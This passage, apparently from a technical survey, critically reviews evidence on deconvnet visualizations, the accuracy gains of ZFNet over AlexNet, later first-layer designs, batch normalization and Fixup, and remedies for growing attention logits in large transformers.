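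They tested guided backpropagation but not the deconvnet, and their code had a bug that kept the pictures identical even when the early layers were random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the bug, as they report in *When Explanations Lie*, and repeated the test without it, this time including the deconvnet. The deconvnet's pictures still did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

Some researchers dispute that failing the test makes a method useless. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient do equally well in a modified version of the test. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that pictures from guided backpropagation and several related methods show which information from the input the network used, and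 that people have misread them as showing how important each pixel was. On this account, the pictures should survive randomization because random weights still carry that information. When Zheng and colleagues instead set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, the pictures lost much of their content, as the account predicts. They did not test the deconvnet, but its pictures are closely related to those from guided backpropagation.

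### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus had already run a check that didn't use the backward pass. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network again at each position, and recorded the probability of the correct label and the total activation of the strongest feature map in the fifth layer.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". So the network was using the dog and not just the background. The strongest feature map also lost much of its activation when the square covered the region shown in its deconvnet picture. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other pictures.

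The occlusion results are trustworthy, but they are a weak test of the deconvnet. Sixt and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to occlusion, because it changes only the input and measures the output. However, a fifth-layer unit in the redesigned network draws on a region 139 pixels wide, and covering part of that region will usually lower a strong activation whatever the unit detects. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that the position of a deconvnet picture mostly reflects the extent of this region, which is set by the architecture, not learned. The test therefore confirms that the picture is in the right place, but not that it shows the right pattern. Zeiler and Fergus published three examples of the test, all for the fifth layer.

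Two of these examples also show that a picture of a strong feature does not explain the network's label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of several people with a dog, the strongest map responded to the faces, but the label depended on the dog.

Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to test whether the network recognizes the same body part in different dogs. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs and measured how often the resulting changes in activation disagreed in direction between photographs. In the fifth layer the disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared. The sample is very small, but the result, which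 doesn't depend on the deconvnet, suggests that the fifth layer represents eyes similarly in different dogs.

### Whether the aliasing diagnosis survives

Most of the criticism does not affect the aliasing diagnosis. The complaint about later layers cannot apply, because a projection from the second layer never passes through them. The projection does use the early weights, which matter most. When Nie and colleagues randomized only the first layer of a trained VGG network, the guided backpropagation picture became blurry, whereas randomizing a late convolutional layer did little harm.

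Deconvnets partly copy their input, but this does not undermine the diagnosis either, because Zeiler and Fergus based it on patterns that were not in the photographs. Copying would explain why a deconvnet's picture resembles the photograph. The other patterns must have come from the network or from the deconvnet itself.

Some of the improvement between the two sets of pictures may come from how the deconvnet draws them. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) showed that writing overlapping copies of a filter onto an image creates a regular pattern whenever the filter size is not a multiple of the stride, because some pixels receive more copies than others. AlexNet's first layer has 11-pixel filters and a stride of 4, so each pixel lies under two or three filter positions in each direction and receives between 4 and 9 copies in total. The redesigned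 layer has 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2, so each pixel receives between 9 and 16. The redesign reduced the ratio between the most and least covered pixels from 2.25 to 1.78 and made the pattern repeat every 2 pixels instead of every 4, which is harder to see.

Unpooling places its values irregularly, which should weaken such a pattern, but the published pictures don't show by how much. Blurring the photographs before the forward pass would settle the question, because it removes the fine detail that causes aliasing, so any pattern that remains must come from the projection. Zeiler and Fergus did not report such a test.

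The diagnosis of aliasing is probably right anyway, because it can be reached without the deconvnet. Many of AlexNet's printed first-layer filters respond to very fine patterns, and with a stride of 4, the layer's output cannot represent patterns that repeat more often than every 8 pixels. Anyone who knew both facts and some signal processing could have predicted aliasing in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus saw the problem in the deconvnet's visualizations and then changed the stride.

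## Whether the redesigned AlexNet owed its accuracy to the visualizations

When Zeiler and Fergus trained both networks, ZFNet had a top-5 error of 16.5% on ImageNet's validation images, compared with 18.1% for AlexNet. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the visualizations, because Zeiler and Fergus also made changes that the visualizations had not suggested, and they did not test the changes one at a time.

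### The error rates and the missing test

Krizhevsky and colleagues had published an error of 18.2% for a single AlexNet. Zeiler and Fergus came within 0.1 points of that with their own copy, so their baseline is sound. They then widened ZFNet's middle layers and averaged the predictions of several networks:

| Networks | Top-5 error, validation | Top-5 error, test |
|---|---|---|
| One AlexNet (retrained) | 18.1% | |
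| One ZFNet | 16.5% | |
| One ZFNet with wider middle layers | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Five AlexNets (as published in 2012) | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five ZFNets | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Five ZFNets and one wider ZFNet | 14.7% | 14.8% |

The 14.8% error rate was the best published result on this dataset at the time. But slightly more than half of the improvement over a single AlexNet came from widening and averaging, which are unrelated to aliasing. Averaging also shrinks the new design's advantage, since five averaged ZFNets beat five averaged AlexNets by only 1.1 points.

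Zeiler and Fergus also ran ablations, experiments that remove or resize one part of a network to see how much it matters. Some of them changed both designs in the same way. Layers 6 and 7, the two fully connected layers before the output, normally have 4,096 units each:

| Units in layers 6 and 7 | AlexNet | ZFNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 18.8% | 17.6% | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 18.1% | 16.5% | 1.6 |
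| 8,192 | 18.1% | 17.0% | 1.1 |

ZFNet did better than AlexNet in all three comparisons, so its advantage was not due to a lucky training run. It also fitted the training images better, with a top-1 error 2.0 points lower than AlexNet's, compared with 2.1 points lower on the validation images. Either a first layer that passes on more detail or a network with more connections would have this effect.

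The remaining ablations removed whole layers from AlexNet. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised its error to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%. Zeiler and Fergus described these increases as small, although each is more than twice the gain from their redesign. Removing all four layers raised the error to 50.1%, so they concluded that depth matters more than any individual layer.

None of the ablations changed the first layer's filter size or stride. The obvious way to test whether the visualizations led to the higher accuracy would have been to train two more networks, one with only the smaller filters and one with only the smaller stride. Each would have taken roughly another 12 days to train, which may be why the experiment wasn't done.

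### What else changed

The extra multiplications in the new first layer probably gave ZFNet only a minor advantage. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 filters of 363 weights (11 × 11 × 3) at 55 × 55 positions, which takes about 105 million multiplications per image. ZFNet's applies 96 filters of 147 weights (7 × 7 × 3) at 110 × 110 positions, which takes about 171 million. The extra 65 million are less than a tenth of the roughly 700 million that AlexNet needs in total.

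The full connections in layers 3 to 5 are a more serious problem for the comparison. They add at least 180 million multiplications and many new weights, and they were unrelated to the visualizations. Extra capacity in these layers helps, since widening them lowered ZFNet's error from 16.5% to 16.0%. Some of the 1.6-point improvement may come from the full connections.

The search itself may also explain the improvement. Zeiler and Fergus started with someone else's network and tried various architectures until they found better ones. Such a search usually finds an improvement, with or without visualizations. A fair comparison would have given a designer who saw only the error rates the same number of training runs to improve AlexNet.

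### The 2013 ImageNet contest

The contest held later that year comes closest to such a comparison, because many teams started from AlexNet and tried to improve it in their own ways. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), the official ranking, gives these top-5 errors for the best five teams, leaving out entries that used extra training data:

| Team | Top-5 error, test | Approach |
|---|---|---|
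| Clarifai | 11.7% | Several networks, with an architecture chosen using visualization |
| National University of Singapore | 13.0% | Deep networks combined with older methods |
| ZF | 13.5% | Five networks, with architectures chosen using visualization |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6% | Ten networks, with new image transformations and two resolutions |
| OverFeat | 14.2% | Seven networks, applied at many positions and scales |

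Clarifai, a company whose only listed team member was Zeiler, won this contest, though people often credit ZFNet with the win. Zeiler and Fergus entered as ZF and came third. Clarifai lowered its error to 11.2% by adding a network trained on 5,000 categories.

The mistake is easy to make because Zeiler's talk in the ImageNet (2013) workshop programme has almost the same title as the ZFNet paper, and Simonyan and Zisserman cited that paper when they described the best entries of 2013. The paper itself reports 14.8% and notes in a footnote that the contest had since produced better results.

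Clarifai's win is the best evidence from the contest that visualization helped. Zeiler said the deconvnet made it clearer why the network performed well, and that he used this to choose a powerful architecture. A single Clarifai network had an error of 12.5%, lower than any other team's combination of networks. Its training was fairly ordinary, with random crops, mirror images and dropout, which switches off random units to reduce overfitting, so the architecture probably contributed a lot.

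But the contest description doesn't give that architecture, so nobody can check which of its features came from the visualizations. ZF also used a deconvnet and shared a team member with Clarifai, yet finished 1.8 points behind, so the use of a deconvnet doesn't explain the gap between the two entries.

Howard's entry is the most useful comparison for ZF because he kept AlexNet's convolutional layers, including the 11-by-11 filters and the stride of 4. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes changes to how images were used in training and testing. Krizhevsky and colleagues had cut a square from the middle of each photograph, which discarded roughly 30% of the pixels. Howard took training crops from the whole photograph and varied its contrast, brightness and colour. For testing, he averaged predictions over more crops and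 three image sizes.

These changes reduced the error of a single network from 18.2% to 15.9%, a larger gain than ZFNet's. Most of the reduction came from changes to testing. With AlexNet's usual ten views of each test image, Howard's network had an error of 17.4%, compared with 16.5% for ZFNet with ten views. When Howard picked the ten most useful views from his 90, his network's error was 16.0%.

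He also trained networks on patches of 128 by 128 pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224. A stride of 4 on the enlarged patch covers only 2.3 pixels of the original, so these networks sampled the photographs almost as finely as ZFNet did. One of them had an error of 16.2%, slightly worse than the 15.8% of his ordinary network, though it also took in a smaller part of the scene at a time. Combining one of each kind gave an error of 14.5%, the same as combining five ordinary networks.

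Howard's entry and ZF's differed by 0.04 points, or about 44 of the 100,000 test images. Howard evidently got as far as Zeiler and Fergus did in the same contest without changing the first layer. Their redesign could still have been useful, because the two sets of changes could have been combined, and Howard expected his methods to improve Clarifai's networks too.

Minerva, a team from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, also suspected that AlexNet lost detail early on. The team blamed aggressive max-pooling, so it added connections that skipped layers to make up for the loss. It did not mention visualization in its description. The network with these connections had an error of 26.7%, compared with 21.7% for the team's best network, so suspecting the problem was not enough on its own to produce a good fix.

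All of these differences are small compared with the previous year's gap. In the 2012 ImageNet results, AlexNet's team had an error rate of 16.4%, and the next team, which used no neural network, had 26.2%.

### Later tests of the first layer

Three groups trained networks with both kinds of first layer. *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013) described a fast model with 11-by-11 filters and a stride of 4, and an accurate one with 7-by-7 filters and a stride of 2. Fergus was a co-author, so this test was not fully independent. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, used the same software and procedure to train CNN-F, which is similar to AlexNet, and CNN-M, which is similar to ZFNet. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) compared ZF-5, a close copy of ZFNet, with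 a modified AlexNet.

| Networks compared | Top-5 error with stride 4 | Top-5 error with stride 2 | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ZFNet | 18.1% | 16.5% | Second-layer stride, connections in layers 3 to 5 |
| OverFeat, fast and accurate | 16.4% | 14.2% | Number of layers and their widths |
| CNN-F and CNN-M | 16.7% | 13.7% | Widths of four layers, second-layer stride |
| Modified AlexNet and ZF-5 | 13.9% | 14.8% | Position of pooling, second-layer stride, training time |

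The OverFeat comparison is weak evidence about stride because the accurate model also has nearly twice as many connections as the fast one and an additional convolutional layer. Sermanet and colleagues stated that a larger stride hurts accuracy, but they did not train two networks that differed only in stride. The gap also nearly closed when they averaged seven networks of each kind, with errors of 13.9% for the fast models and 13.2% for the accurate ones. In the contest they had used seven fast models and had an error of 14.2%, almost the same as the 14.1% that ZF achieved with five networks of one size.

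Chatfield and colleagues found the largest advantage for the finer first layer, 3.0 points, and they trained both networks the same way, so differences in training can't explain it. But CNN-M, which has the finer first layer, also has more filters than CNN-F, with 96 instead of 64 in the first layer and 512 instead of 256 in each of layers 3 to 5. It also takes more than twice as long to process an image. The study compared networks of different speeds and did not try to isolate the effect of the stride.

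Their third network, CNN-S, also has 7-by-7 filters and a stride of 2 in the first layer, but its second layer has a stride of 1, as in AlexNet, and it pools over larger blocks to compensate. Its error was 13.1%, which was 0.6 points lower than CNN-M's. So the larger second-layer stride that Zeiler and Fergus introduced may have made their network somewhat less accurate.

The last row of the table is the most informative, and it points the other way. Kaiming He and colleagues kept AlexNet's 11-by-11 filters and stride of 4 but moved the first two pooling steps one layer later. This network beat ZF-5 by 0.8 points, although it should have done badly if the stride were the main fault.

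The likely reason is that AlexNet's first pooling step discards most of the first layer's activations. Without that step, the second layer receives all of them, the same number as in ZFNet. In the two better designs, the second layer's inputs are spaced 4 pixels apart in the image, compared with 8 in AlexNet.

This supports Zeiler and Fergus's broader claim that AlexNet discarded too much detail early on, but not their diagnosis that the stride of 4 was the cause. Aliasing in one of the first layer's 96 feature maps also need not lose information. If a fine pattern and a broad one produce the same output from one filter, another filter that responds only to the broad one can distinguish them.

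The test has its own flaws. The modified AlexNet applies the filters of its second and third layers at about four times as many positions as ZF-5 does, which adds a lot of computation. It also trained for 90 epochs, compared with 70 for ZF-5. The test therefore shows only that a network can keep the large stride and still do better than ZFNet, not that a stride of 4 is better than a stride of 2.

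The same experiments included two changes that each reduced the error by about as much as the entire redesign of AlexNet, and neither required anyone to look at a feature map. ZF-5's error of 14.8% was 1.7 points lower than the 16.5% that Zeiler and Fergus had reported for nearly the same network, an improvement that He and colleagues attributed to taking crops from the whole photograph, as Howard had done. They also built two networks based on OverFeat's design, one with five convolutional layers and one with seven, and the extra two layers reduced the error from 13.5% to 12.0%.

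The redesign improved accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points in Zeiler and Fergus's own comparisons. Visualization deserves some of the credit because it drew their attention to the first two layers, where their change probably helped. The full connections in the middle layers should get some credit too, and the experiments don't show exactly how much of the gain came from visualization.

### How first layers changed afterwards

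The first layers of well-known image classifiers did not keep getting finer:

| Network | Year | First-layer filter size | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 11 × 11 | 4 |
| ZFNet | 2013 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
| VGG | 2014 | 3 × 3 | 1 |
| ResNet | 2015 | 7 × 7 | 2 |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 16 × 16 | 16 |
| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 4 × 4 | 4 |

Simonyan and Zisserman noted that the best entries of 2013 had used smaller first-layer filters and strides, and they went further by using 3-by-3 filters with a stride of 1 in every layer of VGG. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7-by-7 patch as one of ZFNet's first-layer filters. If every layer has C feature maps, the three layers have 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² weights, while a single 7-by-7 layer has 49C². The three layers also apply the ReLU three times instead of once. In a test on one VGG network, replacing each pair of 3-by-3 layers with a single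 5-by-5 layer raised the top-1 error by 7%.

But VGG's fine first layers are slow because they apply their filters at every pixel. GoogLeNet, which beat VGG in the 2014 contest, reduced the resolution much more quickly to save computation. When Kaiming He's team designed their 19-layer network the following year, they replaced VGG's first layers with a single layer of 7-by-7 filters and a stride of 2. They did this mainly for speed, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Residual networks kept this first layer. So ZFNet's filter size and stride, which had been the more accurate option in 2013, remained in use, but by 2015 designers were choosing them for speed.

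Vision transformers then went back to strides far larger than AlexNet's. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines information across all the patches. Turning 16-by-16-pixel patches into lists is the same operation as a convolution with 16-by-16 filters and a stride of 16. By the rule that applied to AlexNet, a single feature map with this stride cannot represent patterns that repeat more often than once every 32 pixels.

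With enough filters, though, no information has to be lost. A patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, and the standard base-sized vision transformer turns it into 768 numbers, so the later layers can in principle recover every pixel.

The large stride still causes problems, at least during training. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) replaced the patch layer with about five small convolutions, mostly with 3-by-3 filters, that reduce the resolution in steps. They also removed one of the transformer's later blocks so that both versions needed about the same computation. Their comparison is therefore better controlled than any of those between AlexNet and ZFNet.

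The new version learned faster and was less sensitive to the learning rate. It also trained well with ordinary gradient descent, whereas the original needed AdamW, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. Its top-1 accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher across a wide range of network sizes, and the advantage remained with a much larger training set.

Both versions pass 14 by 14 positions to the transformer, with the same number of values at each position. The gain therefore can't come from keeping more numbers, which was how Zeiler and Fergus explained theirs. More likely, a gradual reduction is easier to learn than a single large one. Xiao and colleagues changed the filter size, the stride and the number of layers together, so they could not separate the effects. They got the idea by noticing that the patch layer broke the usual rules for convolutional networks, and they tested it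 by training networks rather than by visualizing filters.

ConvNeXt suggests that a large stride is not always harmful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes changing a 50-layer residual network step by step to resemble a transformer, checking the accuracy along the way. The finished network borrowed only design choices from transformers, yet it outperformed Swin, the transformer it was modelled on. Its first layer has a stride of 4, the same as AlexNet's. This is a smaller change from the residual network than it seems, because a residual network pools right after its first layer and so also gives the next layer one reading every 4 pixels.

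A larger stride mostly saves computation. Halving the patch size gives four times as many patches, and since a transformer compares every patch with every other, that part of its work grows sixteenfold. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, measured what finer patches bring when cost is less of a constraint. They used Adventurer, a network whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of patches, and reduced the patches in steps until each was a single pixel. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, top-1 accuracy rose at every step:

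| Patch size | Number of patches | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 82.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 83.9% |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 84.3% |
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 84.5% |
| 1 × 1 | 50,176 | 84.6% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that large patches destroy information the network needs. Their results show that finer sampling helps, but two-thirds of the gain comes from the first step. The last network also processes 256 times as many patches as the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

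Their results for smaller images support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 80.0% with images of 64 by 64 pixels and patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and 81.5% with images of 128 by 128 pixels and patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Both settings gave the network 256 patches, but it still used the finer detail inside the larger ones.

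## Later training fixes aimed at activations, from batch normalization to large language models

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed a fix that designers can add to almost any network, whereas the redesign of AlexNet repaired one layer of one network. Batch normalization rescales the input to each unit at every training step, while Xavier and He initialization control the size of the signals only until the first update.

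### Batch normalization

Each layer learns from the activations of the layer below, which change whenever that layer's weights change. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that this would slow training, because each layer has to keep adapting to new inputs. They called this drift internal covariate shift. In a sigmoid network, it could also push units into saturation.

Batch normalization treats each unit separately. It takes the weighted sum x that the unit receives for each example in a mini-batch, subtracts the mean of these sums, and divides by their standard deviation:

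x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The activation function then receives

y = γx̂ + β,

where γ and β are two numbers that the network learns along with its weights. They let gradient descent restore the original scale if that works better.

Suppose a unit receives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a mini-batch of four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With weights ten times larger, the unit would receive 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the normalized values would be the same.

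In a convolutional layer, batch normalization computes the mean and variance of each feature map over all positions and all images in the batch. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace these batch statistics, so the output for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

Backpropagation has to take the normalization into account. In some of Ioffe and Szegedy's first experiments it did not, and the model blew up. They illustrated the problem with the example of a bias that gradient descent increases to lower the loss. Subtracting the mean cancels the increase, so the loss does not change and gradient descent keeps increasing the bias without limit.

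Ioffe and Szegedy tested their idea that drift in layer inputs slows training on a small MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. They plotted the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the inputs to a typical unit in the last hidden layer over 50,000 training steps. These percentiles shifted a lot without batch normalization but were much steadier with it, and the normalized network was more accurate. The published plots are a test of the idea, and nothing suggests that the idea came from them. They also show only one unit from each network and cannot establish that steadier inputs caused the better accuracy.

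The main experiments used Inception, a new version of GoogLeNet, on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the validation images:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
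| Like the third network, but with sigmoid units | never | 69.8% |

Ioffe and Szegedy reported that a network with batch normalization matched Inception's accuracy in 14 times fewer steps. Batch normalization by itself made training 2.3 times faster. To reach the higher figure, they also removed dropout, weakened the penalty on large weights, distorted the training images less and shuffled them more thoroughly. The shuffling alone added about 1% to the accuracy.

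But batch normalization contributed to the rest of the speed-up, because it made the higher learning rate possible. Raising the learning rate fivefold in the original Inception made the weights overflow. Without batch normalization, Inception with sigmoid units never did better than guessing among the 1,000 categories.

A combination of six batch-normalized networks had a top-5 error of 4.82% on the test images. This beat the 4.94% of Kaiming He and colleagues by about 120 images out of 100,000.

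### A test that put the drift back

For three years, most people accepted that batch normalization worked by reducing drift in the inputs to each layer. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), training a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 from Xavier weights. Batch normalization helped as expected, raising test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the layer inputs during training, the drift looked about the same with and without it.

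They then deliberately made the activations drift by adding random noise after each batch normalization layer and changing the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the activations less stable than in a network with no normalization, but training was still almost as fast as with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than without it. If batch normalization worked by keeping each layer's inputs steady, the noise should have cancelled most of the benefit.

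The same noise stopped the network without batch normalization from training at all, so drift can evidently do harm when nothing corrects for it. In the noisy network with batch normalization, the next normalization layer removes much of the shift before it can build up. But this doesn't support the original explanation, because each layer's weights received drifting inputs and learned quickly anyway.

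Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of drift more closely tied to training. They computed the gradient for a layer's weights, updated all the layers below, and computed the gradient again. If lower layers disturb the learning of higher ones, the two gradients should differ, and batch normalization should bring them closer together, but it often moved them further apart. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradient hardly changed without batch normalization. When batch normalization was added, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

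Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. At various points in training, they moved the weights different distances along the gradient and measured how the loss and gradient changed. Without batch normalization, the loss varied widely, especially early in training, and the gradient changed by up to about a hundred times as much as with it. A gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, but it stays accurate over a longer distance when the loss is smoother, which allows larger steps. They also proved that if γ restores the original scale, inserting batch normalization after a layer never increases the size of the gradient with respect to that layer's outputs.

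Other kinds of normalization, such as dividing by the average absolute value, smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalization did. Some made the drift worse than it was without normalization. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the benefits of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

The evidence against the drift explanation is stronger than the evidence for the smoothness explanation. The researchers changed the drift directly and found that training speed hardly depended on it, but they never changed the smoothness on its own. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit of normalization to separating the length of a unit's weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently.

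Part of the 2015 reasoning holds up and doesn't depend on drift. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed out that, with batch normalization, making a layer's weights ten times larger makes their gradient ten times smaller. Large weights therefore grow more slowly, which helps explain why high learning rates stopped breaking the network.

### Deep residual networks without normalization

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) asked in *Fixup Initialization* whether deep residual networks need normalization. They first worked out that without it, He initialization makes the variance of the signal double in every residual block. The block's layers turn its input x into an output F(x) with about the same variance, and the block then adds x to F(x). The 110-layer residual network of 2015 has 54 blocks, so the typical size of its signal would grow by a factor of 2^27, or about 130 million.

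They proved that such an explosion carries over to the gradients. The gradient at a block's input is at least about as large as the loss divided by the size of that input. Enormous outputs usually produce an enormous loss, so the lower blocks receive enormous gradients. Normalization inside each block prevents this by resetting the size of F(x), so each block adds a fixed amount of variance instead of doubling the total.

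Shrinking the weights just enough to keep the variance constant would avoid the explosion, but Zhang and colleagues found that this isn't sufficient. When gradient descent updates all the blocks at once, their effects on the network's output point in nearly the same direction and add up. With L blocks, each one should therefore change the output by only 1/L of the intended total.

This leads to the rules of Fixup initialization:

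- Set the last layer of each block, and the network's final layer, to zero.
- Draw the other weights by a standard rule such as He's. Inside the blocks, multiply them by L^(−1/(2m−2)), where m is the number of layers in a block.
- Add a single-number bias before each layer and activation function, and a single-number multiplier to each block.

For 54 two-layer blocks, the factor in the second rule is 1/√54, or about 0.14. That rule makes very deep networks trainable, while the others only improve the results.

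Zhang and colleagues trained networks with up to 10,000 layers for one epoch on CIFAR-10, using the learning rate that suits batch normalization. Fixup did as well as batch normalization at every depth. Two older methods that control only signal size failed beyond about 100 layers. One of them sets the scale by measuring each block's output, so Fixup's derived scale worked better here than a measured one.

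On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network gave these errors:

| Training method | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 23.6% |
| Batch normalization and mixup | 23.3% |
| Xavier weights, no normalization | 31.5% |
| Fixup, no normalization | 27.6% |
| Fixup and mixup, no normalization | 24.0% |

The Fixup networks fitted their training images better than the batch-normalized ones but did worse on new images. Mixup reduces overfitting by training on blends of two images. Batch normalization had therefore both made the networks trainable and limited overfitting. Better starting weights can replace it for the first purpose, and mixup can mostly replace it for the second. With 101 layers and mixup, the error was still slightly higher for Fixup (21.4%) than for batch normalization (20.8%). In machine translation, Fixup matched or slightly beat layer normalization, which rescales the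 activations for each example separately instead of across a batch.

A fix can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy's plots were accurate, and their network did train faster, but the drift in the plots was probably not what had been slowing it down. Anyone who believed the drift explanation would have looked for ways to hold activations steadier, and so might have missed methods like Fixup, which does nothing to hold them steady once training has begun.

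### Growing attention logits

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer for text splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between tokens. From each token's list, an attention layer computes three shorter lists, a query, a key and a value, using a separate weight matrix for each. The attention logit measures how well one token's query matches another token's key:

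logit = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the query, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For each token, a softmax turns the logits into attention weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of all the values. A layer contains many attention heads, which do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Attention can saturate much like a sigmoid unit. If a token can attend to only two others, with logits of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the query and key matrices each become ten times larger, the logits become 200 and 100, and the second weight falls to about 4 × 10^−44. The slope of an attention weight p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), the same formula as for a sigmoid, so it falls from 0.197 to practically zero.

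*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes this failure in vision transformers with about 8 billion parameters (weights and other learned numbers). The loss diverged after a few thousand steps, and the researchers found extremely large attention logits and heads that put almost all their attention on a single token. They fixed this with query-key normalization, which applies layer normalization to each query and key before multiplying them. This controls the size of the queries and keys however large the weight matrices become. With this change, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally.

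Repeating a comparison at that size takes a lot of compute. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that small models fail in the same way if the learning rate is high enough, so researchers can study the problem with less compute. With query-key normalization, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3, which is very high for a transformer. Measurements showed that the logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. Normalization suits this problem well because it controls length.

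A network may not need to normalize both its queries and its keys. In *QUEST* (2026), a standard base-sized vision transformer crashed after about 20,000 steps, while its largest logits grew along with the lengths of its queries and keys. A version that did not normalize both stayed stable.

Inspection led to two successive changes in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In longer runs and larger models, the developers saw the learned factors that multiply the attention logits grow excessively, followed by sudden jumps in the gradient and the loss. They added query-key normalization, which kept the loss nearly constant, but its own learned multipliers kept growing and the gradient eventually rose too. They therefore removed those multipliers, a change they would have had little reason to make if they had watched only the loss.

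*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists work on internal warning signs besides large logits, including how concentrated the attention weights are and how strongly each layer amplifies changes in its input. It also cites a failure in a fast implementation of attention that researchers traced to biased rounding errors. Normalizing the queries and keys would not necessarily fix that failure.

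### Clipping the weights behind the logits

Query-key normalization does not suit every design. Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion parameters, saves memory with a compressed form of attention that never computes the full keys when the model is in use, so its developers could not normalize the keys. They also trained it with the Muon optimizer instead of the usual AdamW. Muon let models learn more from the same amount of text but, in the developers' experience, made logits explode more often.

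*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report, describes a test model with 53 billion parameters whose largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. According to the report, logits this large usually lead to spikes in the loss and sometimes to divergence. The remedy, QK-Clip, monitors the largest logit S in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ after an update, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query weights and key weights each by √(τ/S). With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, both factors are 0.5, so every logit in that head falls to a quarter of its size.

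Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. QK-Clip acted on 12.7% of the attention heads at least once during the first 70,000 steps. After that, the largest logits stayed below 100 without QK-Clip.

For the controlled test in *Kimi K2*, the developers trained two models with 3 billion parameters, one with QK-Clip and one without, and found almost the same loss. This is good evidence that clipping does no harm in a small model, but it does not show that clipping prevented a failure in the large one. Nobody trained the full model without it, presumably because of the cost. The developers' explanation of why Muon makes logits grow is only a hypothesis, based on how its updates spread across the directions of a weight matrix.

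*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) compares several remedies under the same conditions in models with about 100 million parameters. QK-Clip was unstable at high learning rates. The paper instead proposes adjusting the learning rates of the query and key weights so that the logits cannot change too fast.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a new problem with clipping in a 314-billion-parameter model in which five query heads share each key head. In preliminary experiments, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero. The model's developers estimated that gradients from the different query heads partly cancel in the shared key, which slows its recovery. They therefore moved most of the clipping to the queries. When a head's logits must be reduced to a quarter of their size, the new rule multiplies the key weights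 by about 0.65 and the query weights by about 0.38, instead of 0.5 each.

The developers also found a way to measure the largest logits with little extra computation. Fast implementations of attention never store the full table of logits, and recomputing it would be slow. But the softmax calculation already tracks the largest logit in each row, so the developers changed the program to report one maximum per head.

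### Attention sinks and gated attention

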